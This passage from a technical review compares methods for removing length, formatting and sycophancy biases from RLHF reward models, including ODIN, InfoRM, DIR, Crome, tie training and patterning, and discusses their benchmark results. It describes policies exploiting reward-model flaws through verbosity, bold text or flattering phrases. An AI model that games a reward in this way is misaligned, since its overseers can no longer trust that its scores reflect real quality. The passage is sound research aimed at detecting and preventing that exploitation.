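That fall in accuracy on the annotators' labels still has two possible explanations. Length may have been real evidence of a fuller answer, in which case ODIN discarded something useful. Or the annotators may have been swayed by length itself, in which case a reward model without that bias should disagree with them more often.

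With GPT-4o as judge, the policy trained with ODIN won 28% of comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and lost 31%. Its answers averaged 206 tokens instead of 261. On prompts where annotators had chosen the longer response, it won 26% and lost 40%. On the other prompts, it won 30% and lost 22%. Overall, ODIN shortened answers by about a fifth with little loss of quality, according to a judge that may itself favour longer answers. The policy trained with the balanced-data reward model did worse, winning 25% and losing 45%, and its answers averaged only 125 tokens, well below the 198 of the model before reinforcement learning.

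How much accuracy ODIN lost also depended on the data. Bu and colleagues tested the reward models on a set of multi-turn dialogues, where ODIN's correlation with length was 0.23, compared with 0.66 for the ordinary model. ODIN was only 0.3 points less accurate than the ordinary model on these dialogues, but 6.3 points less accurate on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

ALBM keeps the length head and adds a third head that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

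reward = r_Q + a(prompt) × r_L

The ALBM policy won 37% of comparisons against the ordinary policy and lost 28%, with answers of 228 tokens. ALBM's advantage in reward-model accuracy was less consistent. It scored slightly below the ordinary reward model on the Stack Exchange questions and when the researchers started from Llama-3-8B or a larger Vicuna. The method also brings back some of the original risk, since a policy can again earn reward by writing longer answers wherever a(prompt) is high.

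Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection that apply here. If the feature is spurious but the method subtracts too much of it, removing less fixes the problem. If the feature is partly informative, removing less generally doesn't fix it, because the method cannot separate the useful part from the rest. ALBM tries to separate them using only the prompt as a guide.

### A bottleneck that names no feature

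ODIN works only on a feature that someone has thought to measure. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to avoid this by limiting how much the reward model can retain about a response at all. They used the information bottleneck, an older idea from machine learning, which leads to the objective

maximise I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

X is the text of the prompt and responses, S is the reward model's internal representation of that text, and Y is the annotator's preference. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent and, unlike a correlation, it captures any kind of dependence. I(S; Y) is therefore high when the representation predicts the preference. I(X; S | Y) measures how much information the representation keeps about the text beyond what the preference accounts for, and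 β sets how heavily the objective penalises that extra information.

Neither quantity can be computed directly, so Miao and colleagues optimise a bound. The language model maps each response to a normal distribution instead of a single point, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every dimension of the representation. Training draws a random sample from this distribution, and a small network turns the sample into a reward. The loss is

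−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + β × [KL(chosen) + KL(rejected)]

where each KL term is the divergence of that response's distribution from a standard normal distribution. For one dimension it equals

(μ² + s² − 1)/2 − log s

The KL penalty for a dimension is zero when its mean μ is 0 and its standard deviation s is 1 for every response, so that the dimension contains only noise. A dimension with μ = 2 and s = 0.5 adds 2.3 nats to the penalty, and training preserves it only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh that increase.

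To train InfoRM, the developer needs ordinary comparisons and a value for β, but no list of biases. However, the objective discards information that does not help to predict the labels, so it may keep spurious features, which do help. Length could fit into a single dimension, so keeping it would use little of the bottleneck's capacity. Li and colleagues similarly object that InfoRM cannot guarantee the removal of any particular bias because its objective does not refer to one. In principle, the bottleneck is better suited to removing memorised details and random noise.

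Miao and colleagues' controlled experiment followed the gold-model design of Coste and colleagues, using PPO and flipping a quarter of the labels in some runs. When the policy was optimised against an ordinary reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score rose, and the fall was worse with flipped labels. When it was optimised against InfoRM, both scores kept rising. The added benefit with flipped labels shows that InfoRM's information bottleneck resists random noise, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck removes a shared preference, such as one for longer responses.

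The InfoRM paper also reports results for reward models trained on human comparisons. On prompts about helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy in 54.5% of cases and a policy trained against an ordinary reward model in 12.0%. The ordinary policy in this comparison was a weak baseline because it was trained without a KL penalty.

The compressed representation can also help detect over-optimisation. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag over-optimised answers, such as repetitive or excessively cautious ones, and most of these lay far from the answers the model had produced before reinforcement learning. To create a warning signal, they clustered the policy's answers and measured how far each cluster's centre was from the nearest earlier answer. During training against an ordinary reward model, the signal jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. A developer could use it to stop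 training early without a gold model. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), found the same separation using a distance that accounts for the spread of the earlier answers.

### Penalising information about a named bias

Li and colleagues' own method, DIR, also uses mutual information but applies it to a feature that the developer names:

maximise I(P; X) − λ I(P; b)

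P is the reward model's prediction of which response is better, X is again the prompt with its two responses, and b is a label for the bias, such as whether the first response is longer than the second. Maximising a standard lower bound on I(P; X) is the same as minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, so that part of training is unchanged.

The debiasing part relies on a simple fact about information. The model computes its prediction from its hidden states H, the internal numbers just before the final score, so the prediction cannot contain more information about b than H does. Li and colleagues therefore train a small classifier q to guess b from the difference between the two responses' hidden states. They then penalise the reward model by

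average of log q(correct label) − average of log q(labels taken from other pairs)

If the hidden states contain information about which response is longer, the classifier assigns more probability to the correct label than to labels from other pairs, and the penalty is large. If they contain no such information, the two averages are equal. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails. The penalty is reliable only if the classifier is good, because a weak one may miss length information that remains in the hidden states.

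DIR can remove non-linear relationships that ODIN's correlation measure would miss, but it needs a bias label for every training pair. Length is easy to label by counting tokens, but labelling flattery in real conversations would take a detector or a person. Li and colleagues avoided this by adding the bias themselves.

The results varied widely between biases. For length, the correlation with reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. The ordinary reward model had learned a preference for longer texts even though the chosen texts in its training data averaged 623 tokens, against 707 for the rejected ones. Balancing average lengths is evidently not enough to prevent the bias.

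PPO against the debiased reward nevertheless raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on the nine benchmarks from 62.8% to 66.2%. About three quarters of that gain came from one benchmark, TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Training against an existing reward model without the debiasing term also raised TriviaQA accuracy, to 49.0%. The benchmark gains are therefore weak evidence that removing the length bias helped.

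The effect was much larger for formatting. Li and colleagues added pairs to the training data in which a response in bold type was preferred to an identical plain one, and did the same with lists. The bold pairs made up only 0.7% of the data and the list pairs 1.4%, but an ordinary reward model trained on them preferred bold in 89.0% of cases and lists in 92.5%. With DIR the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Deleting the added pairs reduced the bias about as well, to 49.0% and 52.5%, but that model scored lower on all four parts of RewardBench, another benchmark. DIR scored higher than the ordinary model on three of the four parts and lower on the other, with 93.0% against 98.3%.

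The experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, inserted "Yes, you are right." into some responses. In the hardest setting, 80% of pairs contained the phrase, and in 70% of those it was in the chosen response. The experiment then measured accuracy on clean test pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response.

| Reward model | Clean pairs | Phrase added to the rejected response | Drop |
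|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4% | 79.7% | 6.7 points |
| InfoRM | 86.4% | 84.0% | 2.4 points |
| DIR | 87.2% | 86.2% | 1.0 point |

InfoRM avoided almost two thirds of the drop without any information about the phrase. Its bottleneck reduced the model's reliance on the phrase even though the phrase predicted the labels, so the theoretical objection to InfoRM is incomplete. Specifying the bias helped further in this setting, but when 20% of pairs were contaminated, InfoRM did slightly better than DIR on the altered pairs (86.6% against 85.1%).

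A developer can penalise two biases at once, but in this case each penalty removed less of its bias than it did alone. With 40% of pairs contaminated, penalising sycophancy alone raised accuracy on the altered pairs from 82.6% to 88.6%, while penalising length as well raised it only to 84.4%. The correlation with length fell from 0.481 for the ordinary model to 0.424 with the length penalty alone, but only to 0.445 with both. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench was still highest with both penalties, at 70.0%.

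### Making rewards look alike at every length

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aim for a reward model that is counterfactually invariant to length, meaning that a response would receive the same reward if its length had been different and everything that length does not affect had stayed the same. Formally, r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all lengths z and z′, where T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been at length z.

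Checking this would require both versions of each response, and a preference dataset contains only one. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise something they can observe. They sort responses into bins by length and compare the distribution of rewards in every pair of bins:

loss = ranking loss + λ × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(rewards in one bin, rewards in the other)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ. It searches a broad class of functions for the one whose average differs most between the two distributions, then squares that difference. Unlike a correlation, it can detect differences in spread and shape, so it would penalise the reward that peaked at 200 tokens. The developer must specify the feature and choose the bins and λ, but does not need edited responses.

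The paper also tests a conditional version of the penalty, which compares chosen responses only with chosen ones and rejected only with rejected. The unconditional penalty pushes the reward model to give short and long answers the same distribution of scores, even when long answers really are better more often. The conditional version allows long answers to score higher overall if annotators chose them more often.

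In one sycophancy experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." began the chosen response with 80% probability and the rejected response otherwise. Policies trained with PPO then generated 50 answers to each test prompt. The phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional penalty.

This measure makes small changes look large. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, 92.7% would correspond to a 99.8% chance per answer, and 19.8% to a 96.8% chance. Prompts surely differ, so the real reduction may be much greater, but the reported figures are compatible with a policy that still used the phrase almost every time. The phrase was also a mild kind of sycophancy, because the user's tentative answer was correct in the template for these prompts.

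In another experiment, the policy had to label reviews as positive or negative, using reviews in which one concept was linked to positive sentiment. For example, every positive restaurant review mentioned food. On IMDB film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias more than the unconditional one for all three concepts. But its average accuracy was about 61% on reviews without the concept and 58% on reviews with it, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model in both cases and 88% for the unconditional penalty. Guessing would give about 50% on balanced reviews, so some of the lower bias may only reflect poor classification. On restaurant reviews, both penalties reduced the bias and reached accuracies of 94–99%.

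Wang and colleagues plotted win scores against response length, as Chen and colleagues had done. Both versions of their method, one with an unconditional penalty and one with a conditional penalty, achieved a better trade-off between the two than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. As λ, the weight on their method's penalty, grew, the reward model ranked shorter responses higher. They also grouped demographic terms into 60 bins and tested the policies on decisions about people. The average measured discrimination fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.058 with the unconditional penalty and 0.084 with the conditional one. However, the conditional penalty increased one component, implicit gender bias, from 0.181 to 0.264.

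### What would justify the word "causal"

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot learn exact counterfactual invariance without counterfactual data. They describe equal reward distributions as necessary for this but not sufficient. For example, suppose that long answers score 1 and short ones 0 on half of the prompts, and the scores are reversed on the other half. Half of the long answers and half of the short answers then score 1, so the penalty is zero even though changing the length of any answer changes its reward.

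The condition is necessary only if the parts of a response that length does not affect are statistically independent of length. They may not be. For example, a careful writer may produce answers that are both more accurate and longer, without the length causing the accuracy. A perfectly invariant reward would then still be higher for long answers on average, because they are more accurate. Applying the penalty to this difference would train the reward model to ignore some of the accuracy.

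The conditional penalty, which had the largest effect on sycophancy, is even harder to justify from the causal diagram. Wang and colleagues derive only the unconditional penalty from the diagram. They introduce the conditional one because in practice they care about producing the chosen responses.

Lamparth and colleagues set out what a causal claim about a spurious feature would need. In their causal reading, length is spurious if it has no direct effect on the true reward, so that any influence it has passes through other measured features. They give three conditions under which ordinary observations would identify such features:

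- The data must be rich enough for each feature to vary while the others stay fixed.
- Statistical independence must reflect a missing causal link, and not two effects that happen to cancel out. This assumption is called faithfulness.
- No unmeasured factor may influence both the features and the reward.

Preference data offers little support for any of these assumptions. Features often cannot vary independently, since a very short answer has no room for many bullet points or exclamation marks. Comparisons alone cannot show whether two effects cancel. Unmeasured common causes, such as the care that went into an answer, are plausible and hard to rule out. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because they do not record how an annotator would have judged the same answer at another length.

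According to Lamparth and colleagues, length affects the true reward directly through comprehensiveness and indirectly through hedging and sycophancy. A method that removes the whole association with length removes all of these effects. They therefore call methods that subtract such an association "associational", even if their inventors describe them differently. The penalties in ODIN, DIR and *Beyond Reward Hacking* are associational by the same standard, because they all act on associations in the training data.

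Researchers could get the missing evidence by changing a response's length, keeping its content fixed, and asking people to judge both versions. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee partly do this by generating response pairs designed to separate content from verbosity. The causal claim depends on how well the edits change length without changing content. Wang and colleagues consider it very hard to turn a 100-word response into its 50-word counterpart. If the shorter version also loses an example or a caveat, the comparison no longer isolates length.

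## Changing the preference data

Developers can try to break the correlation between surface features and labels in the preference data by deleting, adding or reweighting comparisons, instead of penalising the reward model for relying on that correlation.

### What deletion costs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how few biased comparisons it takes to give a reward model a preference for formatting. They began with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers, and removed every pair containing bold type or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had one of these formats and the other was the same text without it. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs of this kind per format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version half the time.

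| Share of biased pairs added | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded from the 57.5% that deletion does not fully remove the preference for bold. The evidence for this is weak, because 57.5% of 200 pairs is only about two standard errors above 50%, and a similar deletion in a later experiment gave 49.0%. The drawbacks of deletion are clearer, since in the later experiment it removed 57% of the training pairs and accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Li and colleagues reported the same bias figures for deletion when they tested DIR, so their comparison also appears to involve losing over half the data, not just the added pairs.

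A version of ODIN's two heads that used a count of bold words or list items instead of length did better. It reduced the two preferences to 50.5% and 53.0% and kept RewardBench scores close to those of the original model. Only about 2% of responses contain bold type, so many training batches have none, which leaves no correlation to penalise. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs that contained the format and skipped the penalty for the other batches.

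Retraining a reward model on data designed to counter some biases can make others worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a public reward model before and after other researchers retrained it on such data. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

These preferences carried over into policies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) made a Llama model that already used heavy formatting produce more bold text and lists, even when the reward model ranking its answers had been trained without formatted pairs. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO, which keep generating and scoring new answers, increased this formatting more than one round of DPO with the same number of reward model queries.

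### Pairs that should and should not change the score

Adding comparisons avoids the loss of data. The method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, called Crome, also avoids having to change an answer's length while keeping its content fixed. It changes the content instead:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance.
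2. It rewrites an existing answer to make one of these attributes better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred". These pairs should change the score.
3. The researchers take two answers, either from the original data or from step 2, and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the pair gets the label "tie". These pairs should not change the score.
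4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and add them to the original data.

Preferred pairs use the ordinary comparison loss. For a tie in which the two scores differ by Δ, the loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is lowest when Δ is zero and grows as the scores move apart in either direction.

If the rewrite in step 2 makes an answer clearer but also longer, that pair alone would teach the reward model to favour both clarity and length. Step 3 puts the same two answers under a question that neither addresses and trains the model to score them equally, which discourages a general preference for length. The developer doesn't have to name length or any other spurious feature.

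However, a reward model could satisfy all of these ties and still reward padding in on-topic answers. For example, a reward equal to relevance × (accuracy + length) would give every off-topic answer zero. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that cover this case, rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping its original style. Off-topic ties did best on RewardBench, while content-matched ties did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model still ranks answers correctly after changes that preserve their meaning. Every version with ties beat a version that used only the pairs from step 2.

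The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. RRM is an earlier method that also adds comparisons to the data.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

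Most of Crome's advantage over RRM is in safety, and it did worse on difficult chat comparisons. Judging safety probably depends more on content than on style, so some of the gain may come from the extra examples of good and bad content rather than from removing spurious features. reWordBench is a better test of sensitivity to surface changes. Crome did best on 21 of its 23 transformations when the reward model compared two answers directly. Its average accuracy was still 19.8% below its RewardBench accuracy, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of the sensitivity remained.

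Srivastava and colleagues tested best-of-n by having both Crome and an ordinary reward model choose one of n answers to each of 2,985 prompts, then asking GPT-4 which choice was better. The last column leaves out ties.

| n | Crome better | Ordinary better | Tie | Crome's share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
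| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome's lead grew from 14 to 23 points, but only because the two models' chosen answers tied less often. At every n, Crome won two thirds of the comparisons that were not ties. That share should have risen if the ordinary model had started to over-optimise and Crome had not. The test may have applied too little optimisation to show this, since n = 32 corresponds to a divergence of about 2.5 nats, whereas Coste and colleagues went to 8.4.

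GPT-4's verdicts as judge cannot show that Crome relied less on formatting, because GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version of otherwise identical answers 89.5% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Selecting answers with Crome also gave more correct ones on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where style cannot affect the marking. The Crome paper reports no policy trained against Crome's reward.

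### How ties shrink a spurious weight

Crome uses ties as one part of its method. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of ties alone. In its model, each response's score is a weighted sum of features, some of which determine quality and some of which are spurious. Training by DPO then amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences between the chosen and rejected responses. The same mathematics applies to a reward model that scores responses this way.

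At the start of training, the model is indifferent between the two responses, so each pair pulls the weights towards the features of the chosen one. If chosen responses are longer on average, length gains weight from the first step. While score differences remain small, training settles where

S w = (2/β) m

Here w is the vector of learned weights, m is the average difference between chosen and rejected responses in each feature, S contains the average products of those differences, and β is the KL coefficient in DPO. Take one quality feature q and one spurious feature s, each with an average squared difference of 1, and let c be the average product of their differences. The spurious weight is then

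w_s = (2/β) × (m_s − c m_q) / (1 − c²)

Moya and colleagues identify two ways a spurious feature can gain weight. It may be more common in chosen responses (m_s is not zero), or it may be correlated with quality (c is not zero), in which case it takes some of the weight that belongs to quality. If c = 0.5 and both averages are 0.2, each feature gets a weight of 0.13 × 2/β, so length counts for as much as quality. Collecting more data from the same source improves the estimates of m and S but doesn't change their true values, so the spurious weight remains.

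Under the theorem, the weight is only "generically" nonzero, because the two routes can cancel. In this example they cancel when m_s is 0.1, which is its value if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula and consider only quality. Longer answers then win more often, but only as often as their quality predicts, so a regression that includes both features gives length no weight. In the linear model, length therefore gains weight only if it predicts the labels beyond what the quality features predict, for instance because annotators like long answers or because the features measure quality badly. With Bradley-Terry labels and features that capture quality fully, no spurious weight arises, although *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' post about the paper, makes the stronger claim that one arises even when the labels match true quality perfectly.

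Tie training adds pairs of responses that are equal in quality but differ in spurious features, and picks the "winner" of each pair at random. Suppose the model scores the longer response in a tied pair two points higher. A label that favours the longer response widens the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.12, while a label that favours the shorter one narrows it with one of 0.88, so on average the gap shrinks to zero. Because the two responses have the same quality, these pairs don't directly change the quality weight. Averaged over the random labels, the loss is the same as the one Crome uses for ties.

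In the equation, ties add nothing to the sum used to compute m, but they increase S in the spurious direction. In the same example, suppose a quarter of the training pairs are ties with an average squared spurious difference of 5. The weight on length falls by 69%, and the weight on quality rises from 0.13 × 2/β to 0.18 × 2/β because less of it goes to length. Simulations with five quality features and five spurious ones agreed closely with the theory.

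Moya and colleagues then tested a small neural network that received the features only in scrambled form. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, its accuracy was about 25% and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70% once the training set reached 32,000 pairs.

In their language-model experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and other irrelevant details had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in training. They then tested the model with that correlation intact, removed and reversed.

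| Training data | Intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The gain on the reversed test is large, and performance on the original one does not fall. But a model that ignored the irrelevant details should do about equally well on the last two tests. The higher score on the reversed test may mean that the model had learned to prefer the opposite details, such as older buildings, unless that test was easier. The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model and artificial data, and trained the policy directly on comparisons. It therefore did not test whether ties reduce over-optimisation of a reward model or a preference for length.

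Real ties are harder to find. The researchers suggest letting annotators mark two responses as equally good, or asking a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality and then checking the result. Developers would not need to list the spurious features, as long as the tied responses differed in them. But if annotators call two answers equal because the worse one is longer, training on that false tie teaches the model that length makes up for mistakes. Replying to a commenter who raised a similar problem, the researchers agreed that ties cannot correct errors in the best judgement available, but said that they can reduce reliance on cues that mislead only hastier judgements.

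Ties may also interfere with ordinary training. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training reduced performance on translation and summarisation, but that versions of DPO with a separate probability for ties could use the same pairs without this loss. Using fewer ties might also limit the loss. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each tie would reduce reliance on spurious features and kept the most useful ones. This reduced reliance about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties. The exact calculation requires knowing the spurious features, so they also tried selecting ties by the gap between the model's current scores for the two responses.

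### Reweighting the existing pairs

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect of individual pairs, but used the estimates to reweight an existing dataset. They specified the desired change through RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt comes with a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which the benchmark divides into three splits:

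- **Easy:** the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on Easy and badly on Hard. The method, called patterning, tries to close that gap as follows:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, in this case Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 comparisons from the public Skywork dataset.
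2. Sample 400 slightly altered versions of it by taking noisy training steps that keep its parameters close to their original values.
3. For each version, measure the loss on every training pair and the average loss on each RM-Bench split.
4. For each training pair, calculate whether its loss rises and falls together with the loss on each split. If the versions that fit a pair better also do better on Hard, then giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.
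5. Choose a target change in the three losses, and solve for the smallest set of weight changes that should produce it.
6. Retrain the reward model from the same starting point with the new weights.

The estimate in step 4 is a covariance over the sampled versions:

effect of pair j on split i = −Cov(loss on split i, loss on pair j − average training loss)

These effects form a table X with three rows and 74,508 columns. Step 5 inverts it:

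weight of pair j = 1 + α (X⁺ t)_j

Here t is the target, α sets the strength of the intervention, and X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, which gives the smallest of the many possible solutions. Wang and colleagues used t = (2, −1, −2), aiming for a higher loss on Easy, a slightly lower one on Normal and a lower one on Hard. For the pairs with negative weights, about 5% of the total, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. The calculation assumes small changes, but these were large, so it gives only a direction. Wang and colleagues chose the target and strength by trying several.

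The table gives averages over five training runs. The last row uses a finer target, with separate losses for each split in five domains.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, 3 losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, 15 losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

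With three losses, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, a gain comparable to the best reported for SteerRM, which edits a reward model after training. Accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0 points, and overall accuracy barely changed. The reward model depended less on style but was no better at recognising correct answers. On Normal, where style gives no help, its accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The effect varied by subject. On chat, accuracy on Hard rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, roughly matching its accuracy on Easy, while on code it stayed at 29%.

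The largest side effect was on safety prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. On these, the reward model should prefer a full answer to a refusal. Its accuracy on the Easy version fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, which is close to guessing.

Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. In these pairs, the longer response was better because it answered a harmless question. Patterning had nevertheless reduced their average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and reversed 27% of their labels. Other pairs with a similar difference in length averaged 0.56, so length explains about 60% of the reduction. When the researchers reset the 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the fall on Easy items shrank from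 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the gain on Hard remained at 14.6.

Part of the damage may come from a new preference for refusing. Accuracy on the same safety prompts also fell by 16.8 points on Normal, where the full answer and the refusal have the same style. With the finer target, accuracy on Easy fell by only 1.7 points, but the drop on RewardBench 2 tripled.

Patterning also does more than downweight pairs with a longer chosen response. When Wang and colleagues used weights of similar size based on length alone, Hard accuracy rose to 72.0% but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3%. The model's bias had reversed, and its RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. They did not tune this baseline, so a smaller length adjustment might have done better. The patterning weights had little relation to formatting when the responses were of similar length, so with the three-loss target the method mainly acted on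 length.

The weights also worked for other models in the same family. Without recalculating them, Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and by 13.6 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The gain for Llama 3.1 8B was only 2.8 points. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the estimation, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors.

The gain on Hard is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because Wang and colleagues calculated the weights from losses on RM-Bench and then tested the result on RM-Bench. It shows that reweighting can move a reward model's errors in a chosen direction, but not how well the change would generalise to new prompts. They could have checked this by calculating the weights from half of the prompts and testing on the other half. RewardBench 2 has different prompts, but they consulted it when choosing the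 target, and scores on it fell. Even a gain on prompts they hadn't used would not prove that the bias was gone, since a benchmark covers only a fixed set of responses.

Wang and colleagues did not train a policy against the reweighted reward models. They report only accuracies on fixed pairs, and leave targets based on a policy's behaviour to future work. We therefore do not know whether a policy optimised against the new reward would write shorter or better answers, or refuse harmless requests more often.

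## Editing a reward model after training

Retraining a reward model is expensive, and developers who download a finished one may not have its training data. Developers can instead keep the model's parameters fixed and either correct its scores or change the hidden states from which it computes them.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, corrected the scores. They assume that a reward model's score for a response x is the sum of two parts:

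r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x)

Here r* is the reward to recover, and b is a bonus that depends only on length. The method estimates b at a given length by averaging the model's rewards for already-scored responses of similar length. It then subtracts that average from the score of the response being corrected.

The averages are noisy if the range of lengths is too narrow, and they blur real changes in b if it is too wide. The main version of the method therefore uses LOWESS, a form of locally weighted regression. It fits a straight line around each length, giving more weight to responses of similar length, and then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Huang and colleagues subtract the resulting smooth curve of reward against length from the scores.

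The method needs no preference labels and no access to the reward model's internals. Calibrating 300,000 scored responses took 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred responses can be enough. However, the method assumes that longer responses in the dataset are on average no better than shorter ones. If they are better, the curve includes some of that quality, and subtracting the curve removes that quality from the reward.

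The best version of the method subtracted a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character before fitting the curve of reward against length. It raised the accuracy of 33 reward models on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023, whereas the fixed penalty alone reduced it to 0.209. The researchers measured this correlation on the same responses they used to fit the curve, so it should be near zero by construction, and the accuracy gain is better evidence. Fitting the reward against the number of headers, lists and bold phrases instead of length gave a smaller average accuracy gain of 1.86 points.

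Huang and colleagues also trained policies with DPO. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they took five answers that other researchers had sampled from the model to be trained, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a training pair. They did this for every combination of two language models and two reward models. They then tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for differences in answer length. Calibrating the rewards raised this win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B. A fixed length penalty also raised it, but by less. There was much to correct, because both reward models had a strong length bias before calibration.

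### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues edited the last hidden state, the list of numbers that the reward model's final layer turns into a score. Their method, mechanistic reward shaping, looks for a direction in the space of hidden states that corresponds to a bias. For length, they computed the average hidden state for padded correct solutions to mathematics problems and subtracted the average for concise ones. Scaling the result to length one gives a vector p, called a probe. They then replace each hidden state h with

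h_new = h − α (p · h) p

The product p · h is the component of h along the probe's direction, and setting α = 1 removes it completely. If the final layer computes the reward as w · h, the edit changes the reward by −α (p · h)(w · p), so it has no effect when w is perpendicular to p. To remove several biases, Fein and colleagues first make the probes perpendicular to one another. The method requires access to the hidden states and a set of contrasting examples, usually made from about 500 questions per dataset.

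The table shows how often five reward models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Padded, before | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
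| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

Unlike a length penalty, the edit can correct a bias in either direction. It removed DeBERTa's bias towards padded answers and reduced the newer models' bias against them, although the improvement for Skywork Llama 8B was not statistically significant. After the edit, DeBERTa did slightly worse than chance on both padded and unpadded answers, so its earlier success on padded ones had come from their length.

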